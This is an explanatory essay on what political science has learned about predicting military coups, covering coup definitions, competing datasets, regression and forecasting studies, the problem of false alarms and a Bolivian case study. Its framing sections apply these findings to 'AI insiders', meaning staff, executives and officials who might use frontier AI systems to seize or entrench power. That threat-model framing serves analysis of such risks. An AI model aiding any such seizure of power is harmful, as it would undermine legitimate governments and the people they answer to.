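# Empirical Predictors of Military Coups and Their Relevance to AI Insiders

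## What counts as a coup, how coups are counted, and who AI insiders are

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers, or by other people inside a state, to remove the person who governs it. Rulers rely on armed force to stay in office, and the people who supply that force can also turn it against them. Since 1950, soldiers and civilian officials have made more than 490 such attempts worldwide, and about half have succeeded. By comparing the countries and years in which coups were attempted with the far larger number in which none were, political scientists have learned a fair amount about when people entrusted with decisive force use it against those they serve. A few companies and governments now control the most capable AI systems. If those systems become as decisive as armies have been, the people who build, run and command them will hold a position similar to that of soldiers. It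 is an open question whether any of the findings about soldiers apply to them.

### What a coup is

Much recent research uses a definition that two political scientists, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, drew up after comparing 14 earlier ones. Their 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive.

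A coup has to target the chief executive. When a handful of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne class the revolt as a mutiny.

The perpetrators of a coup must belong to the state. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, so his overthrow counts as an invasion rather than a coup. The removal of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although it would probably not have happened without the CIA. The perpetrators can be civilian officials or soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the army. A definition limited to soldiers would exclude his attempt. Powell and Thyne argue that it would also bias the record towards successes, because it would omit civilians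 who start a coup but never win over the army.

The attempt also has to be illegal. Khaled el-Azm lawfully became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence in the assembly, after the previous premier's cabinet resigned, so Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup. El-Azm soon dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. They do not count this bid for powers beyond the constitution either, because he was already the ruler. Political scientists call such a bid by a sitting ruler a self-coup, or *autogolpe*.

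Finally, an event counts as a coup attempt only if someone visibly tries to take power. In October 2000, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. This doesn't count because no one had yet tried to take power, and no one can know whether the officers would have gone through with it.

On this definition, a coup attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held it for three, so their attempt counts as a failure. The seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as Powell and Thyne concede, but researchers can check it against newspaper reports. Under an older test, a coup succeeds if the conspirators install a government of their own choosing, which requires knowing what they wanted. That is hard to judge in cases like Mauritania, where the officers who overthrew the president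 in 2005 went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from standing.

### From 2,141 reports to 457 attempts

Powell and Thyne began with the 14 earlier datasets, which together contained 2,141 candidate events between 1950 and 2006. Merging overlapping entries left 1,259 alleged coups. For 377 of these, two or more sources agreed on the exact date and outcome. Powell and Thyne searched press archives and histories for the rest and could confirm only 73. A search of major media up to 2010 added seven more. The final list has 457 attempts in 94 states, and 227 of the attempts succeeded.

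Powell and Thyne therefore excluded nearly two thirds of the alleged coups. They found no evidence that 171 of them had happened. In another 167, nobody had made an overt move; most of these were plots and rumours. A further 153 were insurgent fighting, and 52 were self-coups. A scholar who used the unfiltered list would have been explaining a mixture of coups, civil wars and rumours, so some of the "causes of coups" in older studies may be causes of the other cases instead.

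The list has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the international press. Powell and Thyne prefer to cite the *New York Times* and do so for 77 percent of events. To check for bias, they tested whether the alleged coups they could not verify clustered in particular regions or periods, and found no statistically significant pattern. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covers only events that an earlier scholar had noticed. A failed coup that no one outside the country reported would appear in neither list.

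Powell and Thyne still maintain their dataset, which by the end of 2023 had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) recounts how, within eight weeks in late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), published in July, gives a total of "more than 490" since 1950. Powell and Thyne later added a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that larger updates would bring "substantial revisions", so any exact total for 2026 is provisional.

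### Other lists, and the plots that none of them captures well

Other teams define and count coups differently. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, introduced the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers only coups led by officers of the regular armed forces and counts them as successful only after ten days in power. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, built the Colpus dataset to record who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their relationship to the ruling regime. The Center for Systemic Peace requires a full month in power for a success. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois uses the broadest definition, which also includes self-coups, attempts by rebels, and conspiracies.

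| Dataset | Years | Events | Successful | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | Soldiers or civilian insiders; seven days in power |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | Military officers only; ten days |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | One month |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | Includes self-coups and 281 conspiracies |

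The month-long rule probably explains why the Center for Systemic Peace has more attempts but fewer successes than the two lists above it. Lists with similar totals can also include different events. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. In one update, the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

Some of these disputes are about how to apply a rule that everyone accepts. Powell and Thyne leave out Amin's fall as the work of a foreign army, yet they include the overthrow of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic the same year, in which French paratroopers played the leading role. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* rechecked the list and removed Bokassa's overthrow, because it required at least one perpetrator to be a current member of the military or security forces, and the man who replaced Bokassa had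 already broken with the regime.

Plots that were never launched are the largest gap in the data. Powell and Thyne deliberately exclude them, as do Albrecht and colleagues. The Center for Systemic Peace lists plots but is less confident in its coverage of them than of actual coups. The Cline Center lists 281 conspiracies, which is surely a fraction of the true number. The line between a conspiracy and an attempt is also not always clear. The Cline Center's coders first recorded the events of December 2022 in Brazil as an attempted coup, then reclassified them as a conspiracy. Powell and Thyne distrust records of plots because large news organizations often don't report foiled ones, and governments have a motive to invent them as a pretext for arrests. Apparent attempts can also be faked. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* flags a case as possibly staged when the ruler supplies the only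 evidence and opponents accuse the ruler of having arranged it.

Coup data therefore cover people who decided to act. They contain almost nothing about officers who discussed a coup but did not attempt one, and there may be far more of these officers.

### Predictors and base rates

A predictor is a measurable condition associated with a higher or lower probability of a coup, whether or not it affects that probability, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Researchers usually treat one country in one year as a single observation, called a country-year, and test whether coup attempts are more common in country-years where the condition holds.

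This method works better for slow-moving conditions than for sudden ones. In its study of the 2025 events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) distinguishes structural root factors, the political dynamics closer to the crisis, and its immediate trigger. Income data are available for a country in almost any year since 1950, but nobody has a worldwide series on quarrels between presidents and the commanders of their guards. Cross-national research is therefore better at identifying countries at risk than at predicting exactly when a coup will happen.

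Any predictor has to be interpreted against the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole population. The 491 coup attempts up to 2023 occurred over some 12,000 country-years, or about four per hundred country-years. A country with a condition that tripled this risk would still have no attempt in roughly 88 years out of a hundred. The rate is also an average over the whole period, and attempts have become rarer since their peak in the mid-1960s.

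Predicting coup attempts is a separate task from predicting whether they succeed. Powell and Thyne count 169 attempts in Africa and 12 in Europe between 1950 and 2010. Success rates varied much less, from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia outside Europe, where the rate was 33 percent but based on only 12 attempts. The factors that make coups more common in some regions seem to have little effect on whether an attempt succeeds. A likely reason is that few people attempt a coup that looks hopeless, so the success rate leaves out most of the hopeless cases.

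### When an attempt is worth the risk

Economists and political scientists often express that choice as a comparison of expected utilities, in which each possible outcome has a value that the plotter weights by its probability. Let *p* be the plotters' own estimate of their chance of success and *B* the value to them of succeeding. Let *C* be the value of what follows failure, normally a large negative number, since it may mean prison, exile or death. *S* is the value of the status quo. An attempt is worth making when

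*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C* > *S*,

which, so long as success is better than failure, is the same as

*p* > (*S* − *C*) / (*B* − *C*).

Suppose a colonel values ruling the country at 100, a failed coup at −200 and an ordinary career at 10 (the numbers in this example are invented). A coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 210/300, or 70 percent. At 60 percent, its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20, which is less than 10, so the colonel doesn't attempt it. If he then learns that the president intends to arrest him, the value of doing nothing drops to −80 and the threshold falls to 120/300, or 40 percent. He now prefers the coup because −20 is better than −80, even though the coup's chance of success and rewards haven't changed.

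No one can measure these quantities in a real conspiracy, but the formula is useful for sorting predictors by the term they affect. A pay cut or a threatened purge lowers *S*. A rival armed force loyal to the ruler lowers *p*, while oil revenue that goes to whoever holds power raises *B*. All four terms affect whether anyone attempts a coup. Once troops are moving, grievances matter less and the outcome depends mostly on whether other units join or resist.

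The formula also treats the plotters as one person, although a general and a captain would put quite different numbers into it. Albrecht and colleagues separate coups by elite officers, who already belong to the political leadership, from coups by combat officers, who do not. Of their 477 coups, combat officers led 286, but elite officers were much more likely to succeed. The two groups differ more in political position than in rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led Egypt's 1952 coup as an outsider and when he led another in 1954 as a member of the ruling junta. Albrecht and colleagues code the first as a combat officers' coup and the second as an elite officers' coup. Civilians also lead a small number of coups, according to *Coup leaders*, a dataset by Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) on who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020.

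### AI insiders

An AI insider is a person with authorized access to, or authority over, a frontier AI system (one of the most capable systems of its time). A thief who steals such a system from outside is not an insider, just as an invading army does not carry out a coup. AI insiders hold very different positions, much like coup-makers do.

Staff are the engineers, researchers and security personnel who can alter a system, copy it or disable its safeguards, but do not decide what the organization does with it. They resemble combat officers in that they have direct access to the equipment, are not part of the ruling circle, and would have to evade or defy their superiors to act on their own.

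Leaders are the executives and directors who give the orders. Their counterparts in a state are elite officers and ministers. When some leaders remove another, the event resembles a palace coup, in which members of a ruler's inner circle remove the ruler. But a board's dismissal of its chief executive would fail Powell and Thyne's test, because a company is not a state and the dismissal is normally legal.

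State officials are the ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs of a government that controls a frontier system. They are already elites inside the state, so if they used AI to unseat the executive, that would be a coup attempt in the ordinary sense. A head of government who used it to escape legal limits would be carrying out a self-coup. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their list, so predictors estimated from it do not cover that case. Those predictors also do not cover a company executive who moved against a government without accomplices inside the state. Researchers can compare the mechanisms in these two cases with those of past coups, but they cannot get a base rate from the coup record.

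## How well coups can be predicted: 66 candidate causes and the forecasting models

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups and agree on few of them, partly because of how they test them. Their main tool is regression, which estimates how the probability of a coup changes with one factor while other factors stay constant, and the result depends on which other factors the researcher includes. For example, military spending might seem to matter in a regression that includes income, but not once civil war is added. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (2016), Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt reviewed 42 studies and found that even the most commonly included factor, income per head, appeared in fewer than 80 percent of them. They warn that with so little agreement on what to include, researchers may pick the combination that favours their own theory.

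### Three million regressions

Gassebner and colleagues therefore ran the combinations systematically, a method economists call extreme bounds analysis. Their data cover 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, with one observation per country per month. The outcome is whether a coup attempt on Powell and Thyne's list occurred in that country that month. They tested 66 factors. They included seven in every regression because at least a dozen earlier studies had used them: income per head, its growth in the previous year, democracy, whether the country had already had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. The other 59 were candidates.

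To test purges, for example, Gassebner and colleagues started with an equation containing purges and the seven standard factors. They then added the other 58 candidates one, two and three at a time, in every combination, which took 32,564 regressions for purges alone. Each regression gives a coefficient (here, the estimated change in the monthly probability of a coup attempt) and a margin of error, which together describe a bell curve of plausible values. They pooled these curves and measured the share of the area that lay on one side of zero. A share of 0.5, the minimum, means that the effect is as likely to be positive as negative. If the share is near 1, purges go with more coup attempts almost regardless of what else is in the equation. A factor counts as robust if its share is above 0.9.

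They did the same for the other candidates and for the seven standard factors. One round of tests compared countries within the same region. Another compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of permanent traits such as geography or colonial past. The two rounds together took just over three million regressions.

The 0.9 threshold is more lenient than the method's original standard, under which a factor failed if its effect could have had the opposite sign in even one of thousands of regressions. The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected that no factor could pass that test and proposed the share-of-area rule instead. Some economists prefer a threshold of 0.95, which only one of the 59 candidates, government crises, passes in the regional comparison.

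### What passed and what failed

Among the standard factors, slow growth and earlier coups passed, while income and democracy failed. Only eight of the 59 candidates passed. The table shows the main results from the regional comparison.

| Factor | Average coefficient | Share on one side of zero | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any earlier coup | 0.0132 | 0.9969 | Yes |
| Government crises | 0.0057 | 0.9907 | Yes |
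| Growth in income per head | −0.0148 | 0.9557 | Yes |
| Purges | 0.0045 | 0.9352 | Yes |
| Repression | 0.0012 | 0.9325 | Yes |
| General strikes | 0.0014 | 0.9308 | Yes |
| Population growth | −0.0592 | 0.9286 | Yes |
| Secure property rights | −0.0008 | 0.9148 | Yes |
| Share of democracies in the region | −0.0069 | 0.9005 | Yes |
| Chief executive is a military officer | 0.0017 | 0.8634 | No |
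| Number of military personnel | −0.0003 | 0.7405 | No |
| Income per head | −0.0002 | 0.7041 | No |
| Military spending | −0.0003 | 0.6744 | No |
| Democracy | 0.0004 | 0.6156 | No |
| IMF programme | −0.0001 | 0.6048 | No |
| Number of separate military organizations | 0.00001 | 0.5064 | No |

The factors have different units, so their coefficients don't show which one matters most, but they do give a sense of scale. The base rate of about four attempts per hundred country-years is roughly 0.3 percent a month. One more government crisis in a year is associated with an increase of 0.57 percentage points a month, which nearly triples that rate. A five-point drop in growth is associated with an increase of only about 0.07 points a month, or roughly a fifth of the base rate. Earlier coups have the largest coefficient of the yes-or-no factors, but it is hard to interpret, as Bolivia's history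 illustrates.

Gassebner and colleagues did not expect some of these results. They had reasoned that repressive governments would deter plotters with the threat of harsh punishment, but repression is associated with more coups. Population growth is associated with fewer coups, although the only earlier study to test it had predicted the opposite. Gassebner and colleagues do not explain this result.

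Some of the robust factors are also very close to the event they predict. A government crisis is more or less by definition a threat to the government's survival. The eighth candidate to pass, which the table omits, is an index of how likely observers think political instability and violence are. Growth is measured the year before the coup, but purges are counted in the same year as the coup, so the count can include purges that followed a failed attempt. These factors may be good warning signs without explaining much, and Gassebner and colleagues claim only to have found correlations.

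When they compared each country only with itself, growth still passed, at 0.93. General strikes narrowly failed, while civil war and riots now passed.

### Why a factor can fail and still matter

Gassebner and colleagues stress that a factor can fail this test and still affect coups. Controls can hide a cause that works indirectly. If poverty leads to strikes and government crises, and these lead to coups, then a regression that holds strikes and crises constant leaves out this effect of poverty. Income could therefore fail the test even if poverty were the underlying cause.

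Some factors probably have opposing links to coup risk. Higher military spending may satisfy officers, but rulers also raise it when they fear a coup, so the average effect can be close to zero even though both mechanisms are real. The analysis also assumes that each effect is linear in the factor or its logarithm, so it would miss an effect that appears only below a certain level or only in certain countries.

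The evidence against military predictors applies much more to the army's size and money than to its political power, because most of the military factors that failed measure its head count or budget. The test of coup-proofing used the number of separate armed organizations, which does not show whom their commanders obey. No factor measured officers' complaints about promotion, or the army's political influence in countries where a civilian holds the top office. The closest factor was whether the chief executive was a military officer, which missed the threshold at 0.86 but was statistically significant in 63 percent of the regressions.

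### Do economic crises cause coups?

Growth passed the test, but economists and political scientists have argued about it for decades. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They concluded that even dictators have strong reasons to promote growth, because poor economic performance may lead to their removal by force. Gassebner and colleagues summarize the results as showing a significant effect for income per head but no consistent effect for growth, so the evidence is better for poverty than for slowdowns.

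Later findings are mixed. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) identified low income and a lack of growth as the core causes common to coups and civil wars in Africa. *Economic Growth and Coup Attempts*, an early draft by Krishnarajan, found that growth mattered after the Cold War but not during it. Gassebner and colleagues list 21 studies that tested growth, and only eight found a consistently significant effect. However, 20 of the 21 estimated that slower growth goes with more coups, and the other found a curved relationship. These 20 results are not independent, because the studies share much of their data, but if growth were unrelated to coups, more of them should have found the opposite. The effect is more likely real but small, or hard to detect in poor data.

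Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, partly blames the data. Gross domestic product (GDP) figures contain errors, especially in poor countries, and random errors in measuring a factor push its estimated effect towards zero. Earlier studies also mixed temporary shocks, such as a bad harvest, with permanent ones, which may affect plotters differently. Causation may also run the other way, since rumours of a coup can scare off investors and slow the economy.

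Kim estimates how much of each country's growth comes from variation in rainfall and temperature, then tests whether that part of growth predicts coup attempts. Plotters cannot change the weather, so reverse causation is not a concern. A fall in growth caused by a short-run weather shock significantly raised the probability of an attempt across four measures of GDP. Ordinary regressions gave results that Kim describes as close to zero and that varied with the GDP measure.

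This is the best evidence that downturns cause coup attempts, but it works only if weather affects coups solely through growth. *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* (Gerling, 2017) finds that rainfall affected urban protests in 39 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, and that the protests explained by rainfall made a coup attempt more likely. Kim's method is still valid if people protested because a bad season had reduced their income, but if rain affects protest more directly, some of the effect that Kim attributes to growth is due to protest.

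In a 2015 article that Gassebner and colleagues summarize, the political scientist Casper argued that coups are triggered by borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) rather than by economic crises themselves. The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies, and Casper argued that these conditions limit a government's ability to pay off the elites who keep it in power. Casper found a higher risk of coups under IMF programmes between 1975 and 2004, but IMF programmes fell far short of passing the extreme bounds analysis. Countries usually turn to the IMF because they are already in difficulty, so it is hard to separate the effect of the programme from that of the crisis before it.

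*Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a paper by IMF economists, tracked 86 variables in 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. It compared the five years on either side of each coup attempt with calmer periods, a method called an event study. One year before an attempt, growth was on average just over one percentage point lower than in calm times, and about two points lower in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. Energy prices rose unusually fast in low-income countries in the year before an attempt, as did food prices in the Middle East and Central Asia. Government crises, cabinet changes and unrest also became more common, and army recruitment rose at least two years before an attempt.

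Growth fell further in the year of the coup, but annual data cannot show whether this happened before or after the attempt. Even the earlier slowdown is a weak predictor, because growth often drops by a percentage point or two and a coup rarely follows the next year. Cebotari and colleagues did not include IMF programmes among their 86 variables, so their study does not test Casper's claim. Such a test would have been relevant to their recommendation that lenders stay engaged in fragile countries.

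### Two forecasting models

Cebotari and colleagues also built a random forest model to forecast coups a year ahead. A random forest is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether income is below a certain level and then whether a coup occurred recently. They grew 1,000 trees on random samples of the data and averaged the results. The method can capture thresholds and combinations of factors that an ordinary regression misses unless the researcher specifies them beforehand.

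A young population was the strongest predictor in the full sample, and a recent coup was the second strongest. Low income, weak growth, political instability, conflict and a lack of democracy also ranked high. Many of the effects leveled off. For example, extra income reduced the estimated risk only up to about 2,500 dollars per head, adjusted for price differences, and extra growth reduced it only up to 5 or 6 percent. Slow growth also raised the risk more in poor countries than in rich ones. These patterns may partly explain why income failed the extreme bounds test.

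Cebotari and colleagues trained the model on data up to 2019 and tested it on 2020 to 2022. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.878. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a coup than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Of the ten countries that had coups in those three years, all but Myanmar were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk. The model also gave high probabilities to Niger and Gabon, where soldiers seized power in 2023. As the team acknowledge, it relied mainly on lasting differences between countries and less on changes from one year to the next.

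*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup*, a 2026 study by four master's students at the London School of Economics and Political Science, reported quite different results from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. Military influence in government was the best predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. Predicted risk was about ten percentage points higher in countries that had had a coup in the past five years. Declines in electoral democracy also helped predict coups, as did stronger courts, which were unexpectedly associated with more coups. The students suggest that rulers in such countries use the courts against their opponents. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own.

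The LSE team addressed timing by comparing each country's risk with its own past. In 2024, Haiti's score was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they considered fairly low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's average. Weeks later, Haiti had what the team counts as a coup. One success does not show that the method works in general. The scores also make more sense as a ranking than as probabilities, because a 30 percent chance of a coup would be many times the base rate.

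### Why the models disagree about economics

Growth is one of the main predictors in the IMF model but a minor one in the LSE model. The two models used different data. Cebotari and colleagues' IMF model included military spending and the size of the armed forces, but no direct measure of soldiers' influence over the government. Countries where soldiers have that influence are often poor and have often had recent coups, so poverty, weak growth and coup history partly indicate it. These factors add less to a model that measures the influence directly.

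The LSE students also think that economic decline works mostly through institutions: a government runs short of money, fails to pay its soldiers and loses their loyalty. If so, growth figures will add little to a model that already includes the condition of those institutions, even when a recession started the trouble. Economic decline could therefore be a major cause of coups even if growth ranks low as a predictor. The students still advise investors to watch government revenue, military spending and IMF programmes for early signs of a coup.

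Some of the difference may come from the choice of years and events. In the IMF model, economic instability contributed most to coup risk before 2000, but political instability has become more important since then. The LSE data start ten years later than the IMF's and use the Cline Center's list of coups, which is much broader than Powell and Thyne's. The LSE team counts the January 2021 assault on the US Capitol and the January 2023 storming of Brazil's government buildings among the events its model missed, though neither fits Powell and Thyne's definition well.

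Soldiers' political influence could still be the better predictor, since the extreme bounds analysis never tested it directly. But that influence partly results from earlier coups, because officers who have seized power tend to keep some of it. If a model ranks influence first, the ranking may reflect the country's past coups as much as the army's current position.

### CoupCast and other public forecasts

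For several years, CoupCast, developed by Curtis Bell at the nonprofit One Earth Future, published monthly estimates of the probability that each of the world's leaders would fall to a coup that month. In 2019, The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind. It combined a random forest with a set of regressions and used economic conditions, election dates and facts about each leader, such as age and military background. Its training data contained only about 600 coup events.

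The article *Predicting Regime Change* credits CoupCast with predicting upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. Those two successes are hard to judge without knowing how many other countries scored as high and had no upheaval. The published estimates stop in August 2021. One Earth Future's director had come to doubt that the forecasts could influence policy much, and the organization handed the project to the University of Central Florida that December. Jonathan Powell, the co-author of the coup list, now directs the project and planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

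In Michael Ward and Andreas Beger's yearly forecasts, even the riskiest countries have a low probability of a coup attempt. Their *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* (2017) ranked Burundi first of 161 countries, with a 12 percent chance of an attempt. They also found that their method would have ranked Turkey 26th for 2016, when part of its army tried and failed to take power. The United States ranked 103rd for 2017, with a risk of about 2 percent, which they attribute to its high infant mortality for a rich country. Infant mortality is a reasonable proxy for weak government worldwide, but it is little help in judging the loyalty of American generals.

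People can also make forecasts without a statistical model. In 2025, 69 participants answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa in the next six months* put the chance at 28 percent. Soldiers then took power in Madagascar. That outcome is consistent with the forecast, since events with a 28 percent chance should happen more than a quarter of the time. Telling a good forecaster from a bad one takes many such questions.

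### Most alarms are false

Because coups are so rare, even a good model will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 3 of the world's 190 countries will have a coup attempt next year. A model flags 80 percent of the countries where an attempt is coming and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. On average, it will give

0.8 × 3 = 2.4 true alarms and 0.1 × 187 = 18.7 false ones.

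Only about 11 percent of the flagged countries will have a coup attempt. The model will correctly classify about 90 percent of all countries, fewer than the roughly 98 percent a forecaster would get right by always predicting "no coup".

The flags are still informative. A flagged country in this example has an 11 percent chance of an attempt, around thirty times the chance for an unflagged one (about 0.4 percent). Similarly, nine of the IMF model's 25 highest-risk countries had coups over three years, or about 12 percent a year.

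Beger and Ward's forecasts for 2020, on their site Predictive Heuristics, show the same problem in a harder test. They ran their method on the years 2010 to 2019, when only 1.2 percent of country-years had a coup attempt. Its AUC was a respectable 0.81, but its precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be true, averaged 0.047 across stricter and looser thresholds. That is roughly one correct alarm in twenty, about four times better than chance.

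Anyone who uses such a model has to decide how high a risk should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer coups but produces more false alarms, so the right choice depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. An embassy that responds by updating its evacuation plan can easily tolerate 19 false alarms a year. The same number would be too many for a president who arrests officers after each alarm, because arresting loyal officers may give them a reason to plot.

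## Bolivia: how earlier coups and poverty raise the risk of another

Both forecasting models assigned a higher risk to countries that had recently had a coup, and Bolivia has had more coup attempts than any other country. Powell and Thyne list 23 there, all between 1950 and 1984. That is about two attempts every three years, or 16 times the worldwide average. At least two came in May 1981. According to The Conversation, 12 of the 23 failed.

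*Can Bolivia Ever Escape the Coup Trap?* (Chin and Wright, 2024) counts 28 Bolivian coup attempts in the Colpus data between 1946 and the return to democracy in 1982. Coups removed 11 of Bolivia's 24 leaders in that period. Political scientists use the term "coup trap" for this pattern, in which one coup raises the chance of further coups in the same country.

After 1984 Bolivia had no coup attempts for 35 years, although protests forced two presidents to resign early, in 2003 and 2005. In November 2019 the army made President Evo Morales resign amid protests over alleged election fraud. Chin and Wright count this as a coup, but it is not among Powell and Thyne's 23.

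The next attempt came after President Luis Arce dismissed the army commander, General Juan José Zúñiga, on 25 June 2024. Zúñiga had threatened to block Morales from running in the next election. On 26 June Zúñiga's troops occupied the main square of La Paz and tried to storm the presidential palace. Arce confronted him in the hallway and told him to withdraw his men. Within three hours the troops had retreated, Arce had appointed new commanders and Zúñiga was under arrest.

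Chin and Wright think Zúñiga was probably retaliating for his dismissal. Zúñiga told reporters that Arce had ordered the operation to boost his own standing, and RUSI's *Divided Opinions After Failed Coup Underscore Bolivia's Political Fragility* reports that many Bolivians dismissed the events as a self-coup. If Zúñiga was telling the truth, this was not a coup attempt, because nobody was trying to unseat the president.

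### How much poverty matters

Bolivia has long been one of the poorest countries in South America, so its repeated coups have more than one possible explanation. Each coup may have made the next more likely, or poverty may have caused them all. Coups may also have kept the country poor. A simple regression of coups on income would not separate these effects.

Londregan and Poole tried to separate them in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* by estimating the causes of coups and the causes of growth jointly. Alesina, Ozler and colleagues (1992), in *Political Instability and Economic Growth*, later applied the same method to changes of government in general. In simplified form, it uses two equations:

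*c* = *a* × *y* + other influences on coups + *u*

*y* = *b* × *c* + other influences on growth + *v*

Here *c* is a country's underlying propensity to have a coup, which can't be observed directly. In the model, a coup happens whenever *c* rises above zero. Growth is *y*, and *u* and *v* stand for everything unmeasured. The effect of growth on coups is *a*, and the effect of coup-proneness on growth is *b*. One way to estimate both is to find at least one influence on growth that doesn't directly affect coups, and at least one influence on coups that doesn't directly affect growth. If the influence on growth changes, any resulting change in coups must come through growth, so it can be used to estimate *a*. The influence on coups can be used to estimate *b* in the same way.

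Londregan and Poole found that governments in poorer countries were significantly more likely to fall to a coup. A past coup also made another more likely, even after they accounted for how coups and income affect each other.

The Globalist, an online magazine, reports that each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful military coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. It attributes the figure to a "classic study" that it does not name. Its description of a "coup trap" suggests the study is Londregan and Poole's, but the article also mentions that instability tends to depress growth, and they found little sign of that. If the figure is right, a country four times as rich as another has between 9 and 36 percent of the poorer country's risk.

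Other researchers have found a much weaker link between poverty and coups. Income was not a robust predictor in either round of the extreme bounds analysis. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (Galetovic and Sanhueza 2000) describes the effect of income level as weak, unlike the effect of a recent recession. *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* (Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán 2014) studied 18 Latin American countries across the twentieth century and found that coups did not vary with the level of development.

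Londregan and Poole studied which governments were overthrown, while Gassebner and colleagues counted every attempt, so part of poverty's effect could be on whether coups succeed. The choice of countries also matters, because a worldwide sample that includes Switzerland and Chad has a much wider range of incomes than Latin America. Within the region, Argentina was far richer than Bolivia and still had 20 attempts, the second-highest total in the world. Very rich countries hardly ever have coups, but among poor and middle-income countries, income does little to predict which ones will.

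### Whether one coup causes the next

A coup can plausibly make another easier by raising *p*, the plotters' estimate of their chance of success. Gassebner and colleagues point out that plotters have to reassure each other that enough people will take part, and a recent coup shows that this can work. In Madagascar, an army unit that helped Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 turned against him in 2025. A ruler who took office by force will also find it hard to argue that force is illegitimate. Groups linked to the fallen government may try to take power back, as Aya and Tucker (2026) note in *Political Fragility: The Economic Impact of Coups d'État*, a paper for the IMF.

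But the same pattern would appear if coups had no effect on later coups and some countries were simply more prone to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 countries have a 30 percent chance of a coup every year and 90 have a 1 percent chance, regardless of past coups. In an average year, 3 countries from the first group and 0.9 from the second will have a coup. The following year, the countries that have just had one face an average risk of about 23 percent, and the others about 3 percent. A researcher who did not know about the two groups would conclude that a coup makes another one about seven times as likely. The risk would also seem to fade with time, because the longer a country goes without a coup, the more likely it is to belong to the low-risk group.

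The extreme bounds analysis is a partial test. When Gassebner and colleagues compared countries within the same region, those with any earlier coup had a monthly probability of an attempt that was 1.32 percentage points higher (a coefficient of 0.0132), about four times the base rate. When they compared each country only with itself, the coefficient fell to −0.0012, and the share of its distribution on one side of zero fell to 0.68, well below the threshold of 0.9. The countries' permanent traits therefore seem to explain the whole effect.

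Gassebner and colleagues give a more mundane explanation, that this variable changes very little over time. It switches from "no" to "yes" after a country's first coup and never switches back. Because it has the same value in Bolivia's worst years and in its 35 quiet ones, it can't explain the difference between them when Bolivia is compared only with itself. The period before a country's first coup also ends, by definition, in the month of that coup, which makes the period look more dangerous than it was. The estimate is also unstable. It was statistically significant in 73 percent of the regressions, which is compatible with a share of 0.68 only if it was significantly positive with some sets of controls and significantly negative with others.

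The time since the last coup is more informative, because it keeps changing. In the regional comparison, all three terms for it were statistically significant. Their signs imply that the risk falls after a coup and that the fall then slows, but the published coefficients are rounded too heavily to show how many years this takes. When each country was compared with itself, each term narrowly missed significance, but the three together were significant in most regressions. Coups therefore cluster in time within the same country, which permanent traits cannot explain. Fourteen percent of coups happened in a country that had already had one that year.

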